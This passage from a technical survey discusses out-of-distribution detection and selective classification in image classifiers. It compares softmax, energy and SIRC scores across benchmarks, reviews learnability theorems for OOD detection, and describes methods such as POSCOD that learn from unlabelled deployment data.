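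The loss of accuracy also depends on the weight $\alpha$. In a separate series of CIFAR-10 runs, the smallest weight cut FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger lowered FPR95 only a little further, to 5.6%, and raised the error rate to 18.5%. With a similar method based on the energy score, the smallest weight cut FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% with no loss of accuracy on noisy images. In these runs, large improvements in detection tended to reduce accuracy, but a modest improvement was possible without any loss.

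DUL is designed to avoid lowering accuracy on noisy images by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network's outputs determine a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With two classes, parameters of 90 and 10 give the same average probabilities as parameters of 9 and 1, namely 0.9 and 0.1, but the second distribution is much more spread out. DUL trains the network to spread the distribution for sample outliers while keeping the average probabilities unchanged. The system then uses the average probabilities to choose a label and the spread to decide whether to reject the input. In the table, DUL has good detection without lower accuracy on noisy images, though it still needs sample outliers.

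But these accuracies are measured before any rejection, and the table doesn't show how many noisy images the detector accepts. Suppose the classifier labels 88 of 100 noisy images correctly and the detector then rejects 60 of those 88. The accuracy in the table would still be 88%, but the user would receive only 28 correct labels. A method can preserve the classifier's ability to generalise and still reject most of the shifted images it labels correctly, so a test must also count how many of those images the system accepts.

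### Choosing for a particular application

A hospital that starts to receive X-rays from a new scanner could settle much of the question by having doctors label a sample of them. By Chow's rule, applied to the whole source, accepting all the new images is better than rejecting them all when the classifier's accuracy on them is above $1-r$, where a rejection is $r$ times as bad as a wrong label. If $r$ is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so the hospital should accept the images if the classifier labels 92% of them correctly. A sample of 200 is enough to decide this case, because the margin of error is about 4 points. If the accuracy were 78%, a sample of that size would be too small to tell which side of the threshold it was on. A score that separates correct labels from wrong ones within the new source can do better than accepting or rejecting every image, and the hospital could use the same labelled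 sample to check whether it does.

Often nobody can label a sample in time. Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the classifier when the shift is mainly in the background, but consider rejection more important in safety-critical settings such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction can do more harm. However, caution can also make a system less useful. In fog, Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor discarded most of the runway detector's correct outputs.

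If an operator wants to know about the new scanner whether or not it causes errors, the system can flag the change in appearance and still give the label when it is likely to be correct. It can label the sketch of the cat "cat" and also report that the image is unlike the training photographs. These two outputs conflict only when a single accept-or-reject decision has to express both.

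## Is it a mistake to reject an input that would have been misclassified?

A standard OOD test counts the rejection of Cat 2, the cat that the classifier labels a dog, as a false alarm, but a user who would have acted on that label is better off without it. The effect of counting the rejection this way is easiest to see when the trained classifier stays fixed, because its accuracy can't change and any difference in the results comes from the score.

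### Two groupings of the same photographs

A test set contains ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly, ID inputs that it mislabels, and OOD inputs. OOD detection separates the OOD inputs from all the ID inputs. SCOD, the combined task from the third view, separates the correctly labelled ID inputs from everything else. The two groupings differ only in where the mislabelled ID inputs go.

Let $A$ stand for the AUROC between two groups and $e$ for the classifier's error rate on ID inputs. For OOD detection,

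$$A_{\text{detection}} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{OOD, correct}} + e\,A_{\text{OOD, errors}}$$

For SCOD, let $w$ be the share of ID errors among the inputs that the system should reject. Then

$$A_{\text{SCOD}} = (1-w)\,A_{\text{OOD, correct}} + w\,A_{\text{errors, correct}}$$

Both formulas reward a score for ranking correct predictions above OOD inputs. OOD detection also rewards it for ranking ID errors above OOD inputs, while SCOD also rewards it for ranking ID errors below correct predictions.

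In the six-photograph test, the AUROC is 0.75 for OOD detection and 0.78 for SCOD. Suppose a new score raises Cat 2 from 0.80 to 0.97 and does not change the other five photographs' values. The AUROC for OOD detection rises to 0.875, because Cat 2 now scores higher than both aeroplanes. The AUROC for SCOD falls to 0.67, because Cat 2 now scores higher than Dog 1, which the classifier labels correctly. The new score looks better on an OOD benchmark even though it is no better at recognising aeroplanes.

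### Energy against softmax

The energy score can produce this effect because, unlike MSP, it depends on the overall size of the logits. Three invented photographs show what can happen:

| Photograph | Logits for cat and dog | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, labelled "cat" | 8 and 0 | 0.9997 | 8.0 |
| Cat that looks like a dog, labelled "dog" | 9.8 and 10 | 0.55 | 10.6 |
| Aeroplane, labelled "cat" | 2.2 and 0 | 0.90 | 2.3 |

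The energy score ranks both cats above the aeroplane, which is perfect OOD detection, but it ranks the mislabelled cat highest. MSP ranks the correctly labelled cat first, which is perfect for SCOD, although it ranks the aeroplane above the mislabelled cat.

Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern in real networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, where it misclassified 19% of images, and used plant images from iNaturalist as the OOD data. Energy was better than MSP at separating the plants from all ID images. But when only correctly classified ID images were included, the two scores were almost equal, with AUROCs of 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for MSP. Energy's advantage therefore came from the ID errors, which it scored closer to the correct predictions. Energy was worse at SCOD because its AUROC for separating ID errors from correct predictions was only 82.1%, compared with 90.4%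 for MSP.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky later traced the largest logit's advantage on ImageNet-OOD to the same cause. This is to be expected in general, because training fits the softmax outputs to the probabilities of the known classes, and those probabilities determine how likely a label is to be wrong. A score that departs from them to capture something else about an image will probably lose some information about whether the label is wrong.

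### Keeping the softmax information

Xia and Bouganis designed a score called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) to improve the detection of OOD inputs without this loss. It combines a softmax score $S_1$ with a second score $S_2$ computed from the features:

$$C = -\big(S_1^{\max} - S_1\big)\big(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\big)$$

$S_1$ is either MSP or the negative entropy of the softmax probabilities, and $S_1^{\max}$ is its largest possible value. $S_2$ should be unusually low for OOD inputs, and can be either the sum of the absolute feature values or the negative of the residual. The residual measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in ID data. Neither choice of $S_2$ helps to find ID errors by itself, since both have AUROCs of about 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

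Xia and Bouganis choose the constants using only ID data. They set $a$ three standard deviations below the ID average of $S_2$ and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. When $S_1$ is MSP, the first bracket is $1-\text{MSP}$, the network's estimate of its chance of error. The second bracket multiplies this estimate by a factor that stays close to 1 unless the features are unusual.

| Photograph | MSP | $S_2$ | Factor | $C$ |
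|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99 | at the ID average | 1.05 | −0.01 |
| Unclear cat | 0.60 | at the ID average | 1.05 | −0.42 |
| Aeroplane | 0.90 | six standard deviations below | 21 | −2.1 |

MSP alone would reject the unclear cat before the aeroplane, but SIRC rejects the aeroplane first. Among photographs with typical features, the factor is nearly constant, so SIRC retains the softmax information by keeping almost the same order as MSP.

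ViM lacks this protection because it simply adds two scores, the residual and energy. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than guessing. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, ViM accepted 44.6% of the frames, while energy alone accepted 14.2%. Combining the residual with entropy through SIRC raised the share of frames accepted by less than one percentage point.

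SIRC multiplies the estimated error by a factor, so it is poor at catching the very confident mistakes that Li and colleagues emphasised. If the network gives an aeroplane an MSP of 0.9999, a factor of 21 raises the estimated error only to 0.002, and the system will probably accept the image. The best rule in the third view instead adds a term for the likelihood ratio, so it can reject an input however confident the network is.

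### The ranking under each grouping

Xia and Bouganis compared the scores on nine OOD sets and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows seven of the scores on the ResNet-50, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions. The last two columns combine the two kinds of mistake when 10% of inputs are OOD.

| Score | OOD images accepted | Rank | ID errors accepted | OOD images and ID errors accepted | Rank |
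|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 30.1% | 1 | 54.0% | 45.2% | 1 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 35.0% | 2 | 52.1% | 45.8% | 2 |
| Energy | 35.3% | 3 | 69.8% | 57.1% | 5 |
| ViM | 38.1% | 4 | 78.1% | 63.4% | 6 |
| Entropy | 38.2% | 5 | 54.1% | 48.2% | 3 |
| MSP | 43.3% | 6 | 52.1% | 48.9% | 4 |
| GradNorm | 44.4% | 7 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 7 |

Energy and ViM beat both plain softmax scores when only OOD images should be rejected, but lose to both when misclassified ID images should be rejected too. The contrast with an ordinary OOD benchmark is larger than the table shows, because an ordinary benchmark sets the threshold on all ID images, which favours scores that rank misclassified ID images highly.

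All seven scores reject the same 5% of correct predictions, so a user can compare them by the cost of the mistakes they accept. With $F$ for the accepted share of each kind, that cost per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,e\,F_{\text{errors}} + \pi c\,F_{\text{OOD}}$$

On these averages, energy does better than MSP only when $\pi c/(1-\pi)$ is above 0.42. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting an OOD input must be at least 3.8 times as bad as accepting a misclassified ID input for energy to do better. SIRC with entropy and residual does better than MSP once the value is above 0.027, which corresponds to an OOD share of about 2.6% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

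The averages combine very different results from different OOD sets. Xia and Bouganis informally grouped four sets as close to ImageNet-200 in meaning and four as far from it. On the far sets, which include textures and random noise, energy accepted 17.7% of the images on average and MSP accepted 37.6%. On the close sets, energy accepted 46.3% and MSP 44.8%. Energy was therefore worse than MSP on both kinds of mistake for the close sets, however the two are weighted. In tests over a range of OOD shares and relative weights for the two mistakes, energy and ViM were worse than MSP at most settings, while SIRC was better than MSP except where ID errors made up nearly all of the risk.

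### Do other comparisons agree?

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021), which SCOD builds on, uses "unknown" to mean any input that a classifier should not label. For a classifier of lions and tigers, this includes leopards, aeroplanes and any lion that it would mistake for a tiger.

Their smaller benchmark divides CIFAR-100, whose classes come in 20 groups of five. The classifier learns two classes from each group, and the other three serve as near OOD inputs. The far OOD inputs are house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise. The larger benchmark introduced ImageNet-200 and uses 200 related classes as near OOD inputs.

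Kim and colleagues compared MSP with ten other methods. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, was the best at detecting unknowns overall, but no method did well on every kind of unknown. Methods designed to find ID errors were poor at detecting OOD inputs, and popular OOD methods could make ID errors harder to find. This supports the case against judging a score by OOD detection alone, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The ensemble and several of the other methods also change the predicted labels, so part of the difference between methods may come from accuracy.

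Kim and colleagues also found that a flawed OOD set can make a score look good. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 98.2% for the Mahalanobis score with CIFAR-100 as ID data and resized photographs of scenes as OOD data, but the resizing had left artificial noise in the photographs. When Kim and colleagues resized the originals properly and used their 40 CIFAR-100 classes as ID data, the AUROC was 51.8%, close to chance. The classifiers and classes also differed between the two results, but the noise alone made the old images easy to detect regardless of their content.

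*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* gives cleaner evidence, because Zhu and colleagues applied several post-hoc scores to the same trained networks. They confirmed that the OOD methods did detect OOD inputs, and then tested them on ID errors. The table gives the AUROC between correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-100, in percent, for three kinds of network:

| Score | ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
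|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.9 | 88.5 | 86.2 |
| Largest logit | 77.7 | 85.6 | 79.1 |
| Energy | 76.8 | 85.1 | 78.0 |
| ReAct | 74.9 | 85.4 | 68.1 |
| ODIN | 69.0 | 81.0 | 75.7 |

MSP was best on every network, leading energy by about 3 to 8 points. The same general result held on ImageNet. Bernhardt and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently beat a simple softmax baseline at detecting ID errors. They concluded that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily improve detection of ID errors.

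Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best rejection rule for each task. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with cats centred on −2 and dogs on 2, equally common and each with variance 1. An ID input at 0 is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, while one at 4 is almost certainly a dog, so an error detector should reject 0 first. But ID inputs are twice as dense at 0 as at 4, so if OOD inputs are spread evenly, the best OOD detector rejects 4 first. Energy and similar scores act partly like density estimates, so they tend to have the same conflict with error detection.

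The two rules also overlap. OOD inputs that fall between the cats and the dogs have uncertain labels, so MSP detects them too. This helps explain why MSP is hard to beat overall, even though it misses OOD inputs on the far side of either class, where the classifier is most confident.

### A wider range of failures

Classifiers also fail when a camera adds noise or an unfamiliar breed appears. Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores across these causes of failure in the FD-Shifts benchmark. It uses six sources of training data, including camera-trap photographs of wildlife and images of tissue. Each classifier is tested on ordinary images, several kinds of covariate shift and new classes. The main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

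When testing on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID errors, arguing that penalising a score for missing them would draw attention away from the new classes. The result is easier to interpret as a test of detection, but it leaves out errors that a user will encounter, so it needs to be reported alongside the separate result on ID errors.

The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-100 on two networks, a conventional convolutional network (CNN) and a ViT. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

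| Test images | CNN: MSP / largest logit | ViT: MSP / Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2 / 87.6 | 14.2 / 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar members of known classes | 230 / 233 | 70.0 / 158 |
| Corrupted | 289 / 312 | 69.0 / 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 / 318 | 238 / 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 321 / 270 | 255 / 222 |
| House numbers | 533 / 544 | 456 / 470 |

MSP is ahead in every row where the classes are familiar. On new classes, scores designed for OOD detection sometimes beat it by a wide margin, but not on house numbers. Jaeger and colleagues found that plain softmax scores, with or without averaging over random variations of the network, were best or close to best on everything in the benchmark except new classes, and that no method from the literature beat them across the full range.

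Some earlier comparisons may also have underrated MSP because of rounding. A computer that stores probabilities with limited precision rounds values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank those images. MSP separated the ViT's correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 85.9% using the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.9% using 64-bit numbers. The problem is worst for accurate, confident networks, where a new score could appear to beat MSP only because of rounding.

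### Recent evidence

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four training datasets, using a CNN trained from scratch in three ways and a fine-tuned ViT. Small differences in an average can be due to chance, so they used statistical tests to identify the group of scores that they could not distinguish from the best-performing one.

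For ID errors, softmax-type scores were in the leading group on both networks. For OOD inputs, the leaders depended on the network and on how far the OOD images were from the training data, which the researchers measured using CLIP:

| Inputs to reject | Leading scores on the CNN | Leading scores on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ID errors | MSP and other softmax-type scores | MSP and other softmax-type scores |
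| Near OOD | energy, largest logit | no single type |
| Mid-distance and far OOD | mostly scores based on the geometry of the features | mostly scores based on the part of the features that a model of the ID data can't reconstruct |

In the OOD tests, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs. Energy's lead on near OOD inputs therefore can't come from ranking ID errors highly. This limits how far we can generalise from the iNaturalist experiment, in which energy had no real advantage over MSP once the ID errors were removed. Some scores detect new classes better than MSP, at least on some networks.

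The result also seems to conflict with Xia and Bouganis's finding that energy did slightly worse than MSP on close OOD sets, but the two studies may be describing different degrees of similarity. Xia and Bouganis's close sets include ImageNet classes chosen for their similarity to the known ones, while the 2025 study used scenes, textures and house numbers and called the nearest of these "near". The 2025 study also included a resized set of scenes like the one in which Kim and colleagues found artificial noise.

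Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would do well on a new network from eight measurements of its features and weights. Trained on one type of CNN, their predictor produced a shortlist for another type without any OOD data. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%. But each shortlist had about eight scores, so someone would still have to choose among them. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

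Softmax scores thus still detect ID errors better, even when compared with newer scores and tested on a newer type of network, while the best score for detecting new classes varies by setting. For a user who needs a single accept-or-reject decision, the evidence favours starting from a softmax score and adding information about unfamiliar features, as SIRC does. A score chosen only for its OOD benchmark result could easily accept more misclassified inputs.

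### When ID errors and OOD inputs should stay apart

It doesn't make sense to treat ID errors and OOD inputs as one group when different people handle them. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to identify skin conditions. A nurse can correct the classifier when it confuses two conditions it was trained on, but a condition it wasn't trained on needs a specialist.

Let the nurse cost $r_1$ per case and the specialist $r_2$, and let $m$ be the extra cost of sending an unlisted condition to the nurse. If a rejected image has probability $q$ of being OOD, the nurse costs $r_1 + qm$ on average, so the system should choose the specialist when

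$$q > \frac{r_2 - r_1}{m}$$

If the nurse costs 0.1, the specialist 0.4 and a misdirected case 1, the system should send an image to the specialist when $q$ is above 0.3. This second decision requires separating OOD inputs from rejected ID inputs, many of which the classifier would misclassify, and SCOD does not reward that separation.

Energy may be more useful for this second decision than for the first. In the iNaturalist experiment, it separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images as well as MSP did, and from all ID images better than MSP did, so its advantage must have come from separating OOD images from ID errors. A system could use MSP or SIRC to decide whether to act on a label, and then energy to decide who should see a rejected image. This would need to be tested separately for skin conditions. Sorting rejected images by type of uncertainty looks less promising. Jaeger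 and colleagues compared a measure meant to capture ambiguity between known classes with one meant to capture unfamiliarity, and the second did not show the expected advantage on shifted data.

An OOD label is also the right target when there is no classification task. A factory camera used to detect anything unusual on a production line may have no classes to confuse, so there would be no misclassified ID inputs to group with the unusual items. The biologist's search for new species is close to this case.

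Researchers who test a score for general use should also keep the results separate, because they don't know how bad each kind of mistake is for their readers. Suppose 1% of a reader's inputs are OOD and accepting one is five times as bad as accepting an ID error, so $\pi c/(1-\pi)$ is about 0.05. On Xia and Bouganis's averages, SIRC with entropy and residual is then slightly better than MSP, and energy is clearly worse. The reader can work this out from the accepted shares of OOD images and ID errors, together with the classifier's error rate, but not from a single AUROC for OOD images against all ID images.

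## Can the task be solved without saying what the unseen inputs are?

The accepted shares in that calculation come from OOD images that Xia and Bouganis chose, and may differ for a classifier that receives other images. A developer would prefer a detector with a guarantee that holds for any input. Such a detector may not be possible even if the task is clearly stated, because the task may require information that photographs of cats and dogs don't contain.

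### What a guarantee would promise

Learning theorists usually ask whether a task is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. A developer picks a tolerance, such as 5% extra error, and an acceptable chance of failure, such as 1%. The task is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given a number of examples fixed in advance, stays within the tolerance with at most that chance of failure. The same number of examples must be enough for any source of data.

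Ordinary classification can often be solved without saying what the unseen inputs are. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits all the training examples. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs has a chance of at most $0.95^{230}$, or about 0.0000075, of fitting 230 examples. The chance that any such rule fits is therefore below 1%. This argument requires training examples and later inputs to come from the same source, so that a bad rule will probably fail during training. It does not cover a detector that must reject inputs of a kind missing from training. If the training set has no aeroplanes, for example, a detector that wrongly accepts every aeroplane makes no training errors by doing so.

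Fang and colleagues apply the PAC standard to OOD detection, using their weighted risk with the extra "unknown" label. The algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples and picks a rule from an available set $H$. Its expected extra risk must shrink towards zero as $n$ grows:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R(h) \;\le\; \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

The same $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every pair of ID and OOD sources under consideration, so the answer depends on which pairs those are.

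### Two sources that call for opposite rules

Suppose an animal shelter's camera takes half of its cat and dog photographs by day and half at night, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. After deployment, half of the incoming photographs will be OOD. In one possible case, the OOD photographs all show foxes at night, which nobody can tell from the shelter's cats and dogs in the dark. In another, they all show lifelike toy animals by day, which look exactly like real ones. Each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss.

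| Rule | Average cost if the OOD inputs are foxes | Average cost if they are toys |
|---|---|---|
| Accept day photographs only | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Accept night photographs only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Accept everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reject everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The training photographs are the same in both futures, so an algorithm that learns only from them can't choose a different rule for each. Every rule in the table has an average loss of 0.50 across the two futures, and choosing among the rules at random doesn't change that. In at least one future, then, the algorithm's loss is at least 0.25 higher than that of the best rule for that future, however many photographs of cats and dogs it trains on.

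Fang and colleagues start their proof from the OOD share, which ID data don't reveal either. Even if the developer knows that foxes are coming, the best rule depends on how many. When 10% of inputs are foxes, accepting everything costs 0.10 and rejecting the night photographs costs 0.45. When half are foxes, the costs are 0.50 and 0.25. For one fixed pair of sources and an unknown share, they prove that learning is possible exactly when, for every weight $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

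$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

The condition requires a single rule to come as close as possible to the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk at once. With the foxes, the right side is 0, because accepting everything makes no ID mistakes and rejecting everything makes no OOD mistakes. But the left side is 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The paper's first impossibility theorem follows from this condition. If the sources can be any pair, including pairs that overlap, no algorithm can learn the task unless all the available rules accept the same inputs.

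AUROC does not depend on what share of the inputs is unseen, but it still depends on where the unseen inputs come from. Ranking day photographs above night ones gives an AUROC of 0.75 against the foxes and 0.25 against the toys, and the opposite ranking swaps the two figures. Fang and colleagues prove a matching impossibility theorem for AUROC.

### Why separation is not enough

Foxes and toys that look exactly like the shelter's animals are an extreme case. Clear photographs of aeroplanes don't overlap with photographs of cats, so the task might be learnable if we consider only pairs of sources that never produce the same input.

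Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when the set of available rules has a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Their result holds when each input is rejected by at least one rule in the set and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

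Their earlier conference paper conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if a perfect rule was always available. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this using rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. In a simple version, ID inputs are spread evenly over that range, and the OOD source always produces one number that the ID source never produces. The perfect rule rejects only that number, but the training data don't identify it, because any finite sample misses nearly every number in the range. An algorithm that rejects a tenth of the range has about a one in ten chance of rejecting the right number.

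Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a known share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for every separated pair of sources. When 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 0.09, while a system that accepts every input has an expected loss of only 0.10.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

One way to solve the task without specifying the unseen inputs is to limit the number of possible inputs. An algorithm can then memorise its training inputs and accept only those. If the ID and OOD sources don't overlap, it never accepts an OOD input. With $N$ possible inputs and $n$ examples, the share of ID inputs it rejects is on average at most $N/(2.718\,n)$, which is 3.7% for 1,000 possible inputs and 10,000 examples.

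Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected neural networks and for detectors built on them with MSP or energy, separated sources are learnable by a suitable network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but memorising them would take far more examples than anyone could collect. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images.

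This result also assumes that rejecting an ID input is at least as bad as giving it a wrong label. Rejecting Cat 2, the cat that the classifier labels a dog, would then be at least as bad as calling it a dog. People who want the system to reject its own errors would not agree with that.

More useful guarantees come from assumptions about how the two sources are arranged. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish a stronger guarantee, which fixes the number of examples in advance for all sources, from a weaker one, which lets the algorithm keep collecting examples for as long as a particular source requires.

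| Assumption about the sources | Number of examples fixed in advance | Number may depend on the source |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | not learnable | not learnable |
| They are more than a known distance apart | learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width | learnable |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually | learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width | learnable |
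| They don't overlap, and the ID region is convex (without dents or holes) | not learnable | not learnable |
| As in the previous row, and the ID source has a density | not learnable | learnable |

("Not learnable" means that no algorithm works for every pair meeting the assumption. The two convex rows apply to inputs made up of at least two numbers.)

When a gap separates the ID and OOD sources, the algorithm can accept every input within that distance of a training example, since no OOD input can be so close. Suppose ID inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the gap is 0.1. If we divide the range into ten cells, the algorithm can accept a whole cell once it has seen one example there, and after 100 examples it rejects on average at most 3.7% of ID inputs. If each input consists of five numbers, guaranteeing the same limit this way takes about 6.4 million cells and 64 million examples, so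 the data required grow very quickly with the size of the input.

Gradual change in the OOD density helps because it keeps most OOD inputs away from ID ones. If the density is zero at every ID input and rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, at most 1% of the OOD probability lies within 0.1 of any given ID number. This allows some detection of near OOD inputs, a question that Fang and colleagues left open.

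If the ID region is convex, the algorithm can accept everything between its training examples. But if nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, the polygon that joins the training examples leaves out almost all of those inputs. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this case out, but even then no fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution.

Fang and colleagues give another condition that prevents OOD inputs from being concentrated in a small part of the input space. They assume that an equal mixture of the in-distribution and OOD sources has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout a known region of limited size. If the region has size 1 and $b$ is 2, a detector that wrongly accepts 1% of the region accepts at most 4% of OOD inputs. Under this assumption, learning is possible if a perfect rule exists and the set of candidate rules isn't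 too varied.

They also show exactly when the task can be solved if the ID source is one of a finite list and the inputs are bounded. For each ID source on the list, one rule must be nearly the best both on ID inputs and on every OOD source that might accompany it. No rule does this for both the foxes and the toys. To check the condition, a developer would have to describe the possible OOD sources at least roughly.

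### When the system must also reject its own errors

Franc and colleagues prove that SCOD isn't PAC learnable from ID data alone, even though labelled ID data help a system learn which ID inputs it will get wrong. They show that an algorithm able to learn SCOD could also solve the cost-based problem that Fang and colleagues had proved unlearnable.

For example, suppose a user requires the shelter's system to accept half of the ID photographs. Accepting the day photographs lets in every toy but no foxes, and accepting the night photographs lets in every fox but no toys. The classifier makes no errors on ID photographs in this example, so knowing more about its errors can't help decide which half to accept.

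The two impossibility results have different assumptions. Fang and colleagues penalize rejecting an ID input, while Franc and colleagues set a minimum acceptance rate, which the learned system may miss by a small margin. Franc and colleagues' objective doesn't include the OOD share, so their result doesn't depend on the share being unknown. They also compare the learned system with the best possible system, whereas Fang and colleagues compare it with the best of the available rules, which can be an easier standard to meet.

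The SCOD theorem covers algorithms that must work for every possible pair of sources, so it doesn't rule out learning when the sources are known to be far apart. The positive results above don't show that SCOD can be learned in that case, since Garov and Chaudhuri leave the class labels out of their main analysis.

### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

Unlabeled inputs recorded after deployment can supply the missing information. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, three quarters of the shelter's new photographs would be taken at night if the OOD inputs were foxes, and one quarter if they were toys. Comparing the new photographs with the training data therefore shows which rule to use.

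The same comparison works for single images. Let $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ be the OOD share of the record, and let $m(x)$ be how probable an image is in the record divided by how probable it is under the ID source. Then

$$m(x) = (1-\pi_{\text{rec}}) + \pi_{\text{rec}}\,L(x), \qquad L(x) = \frac{m(x) - (1-\pi_{\text{rec}})}{\pi_{\text{rec}}}$$

The missing part of the best rejection rule is the ratio of an image's likelihood under the OOD source to its likelihood under the ID source. If 10% of the record is OOD, an image that is 0.9 times as common in the record as under the ID source has a ratio of 0, and one that is 1.4 times as common has a ratio of 5.

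Narasimhan and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, one of their plug-in estimators (so called because they put estimates into the formula for the best rule):

1. Train a network to predict the classes of labelled ID images, with an extra output that separates those images from the record.
2. Convert the extra output into an estimate of $m(x)$.
3. Average $m(x)$ over some images that the OOD source would never produce. Their likelihood ratio is 0, so the average estimates the ID share of the record.
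4. Calculate $L(x)$ for each new image, and combine it with the classifier's estimated chance of error.

Franc and colleagues propose a similar method, POSCOD, that doesn't need a set of images certain to be ID. It first trains an ordinary classifier. It then trains a second model to estimate the probability that an image comes from the ID set and not from the record, using the image's features $\phi(x)$ and a fitted vector $\theta$, which includes an offset:

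$$P(\text{ID set} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + a + e^{\theta^{\top}[\phi(x);\,1]}}$$

The constant $a$ accounts for the ID images in the record. If the two sets are the same size and half the record is OOD, $a$ is 0.5, so the probability can't exceed two thirds even for a clear image of a cat, because the record contains such images too. Fitting $a$ along with $\theta$ gives an estimate of the record's OOD share. POSCOD then calculates the likelihood ratio, weights it as in the best rule, and adds it to the estimated chance of error. It uses ID data to set the threshold for the required acceptance rate.

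The method assumes that the formula fits the features reasonably well and that the OOD source is not a mixture of the ID source and something else. If a fifth of the "foreign" photographs followed the same distribution as the ID ones, no algorithm could identify them as foreign from the unlabelled record.

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD by plotting the SCOD risk against the share of ID inputs accepted. The risk gave equal weight to the error rate among accepted ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted. The table shows the area under that curve in percent, where lower is better. The last column uses the same rule but learns the likelihood ratio from a clean sample of OOD images.

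| ID data | OOD data | MSP | POSCOD | Clean OOD sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | 17.47 | 6.37 | 6.10 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 13.59 | 7.44 | 8.05 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist plants | 9.35 | 4.16 | 4.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 13.89 | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 13.86 | 13.13 | 7.56 |

In most of these rows, an unlabelled record greatly improved on MSP and was nearly as useful as a clean sample. But for CIFAR-10, whose images closely resemble those of CIFAR-100, the record helped very little, although the clean sample gave a large improvement.

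The method also needed both parts of the rule. On SSB-hard, the POSCOD likelihood ratio alone scored 14.25, more than twice the combined rule's score (lower is better).

### When the training outliers are the wrong ones

In those tests, the record's OOD images came from the same datasets as the test images but were not the same images. Narasimhan and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and tried drawing the record's OOD images both from the same source as the OOD test images and from a different one. They compared their record-based estimator with simpler ones that use only ID data and replace the likelihood ratio with an existing OOD score. The table gives the area under their curve of risk against the share of inputs rejected, where accepting an OOD input counts three times as much as misclassifying an accepted ID input. Lower is better. The ID-only figures are for a score based on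 the sum of absolute feature values.

| OOD images in the test | Record had other OOD images: ID-only / record-based | Record had the same kind: ID-only / record-based |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.223 / 0.289 | 0.196 / 0.221 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.286 / 0.305 | 0.210 / 0.199 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.226 / 0.243 | 0.226 / 0.209 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.294 / 0.187 | 0.223 / 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.241 / 0.249 | 0.318 / 0.218 |

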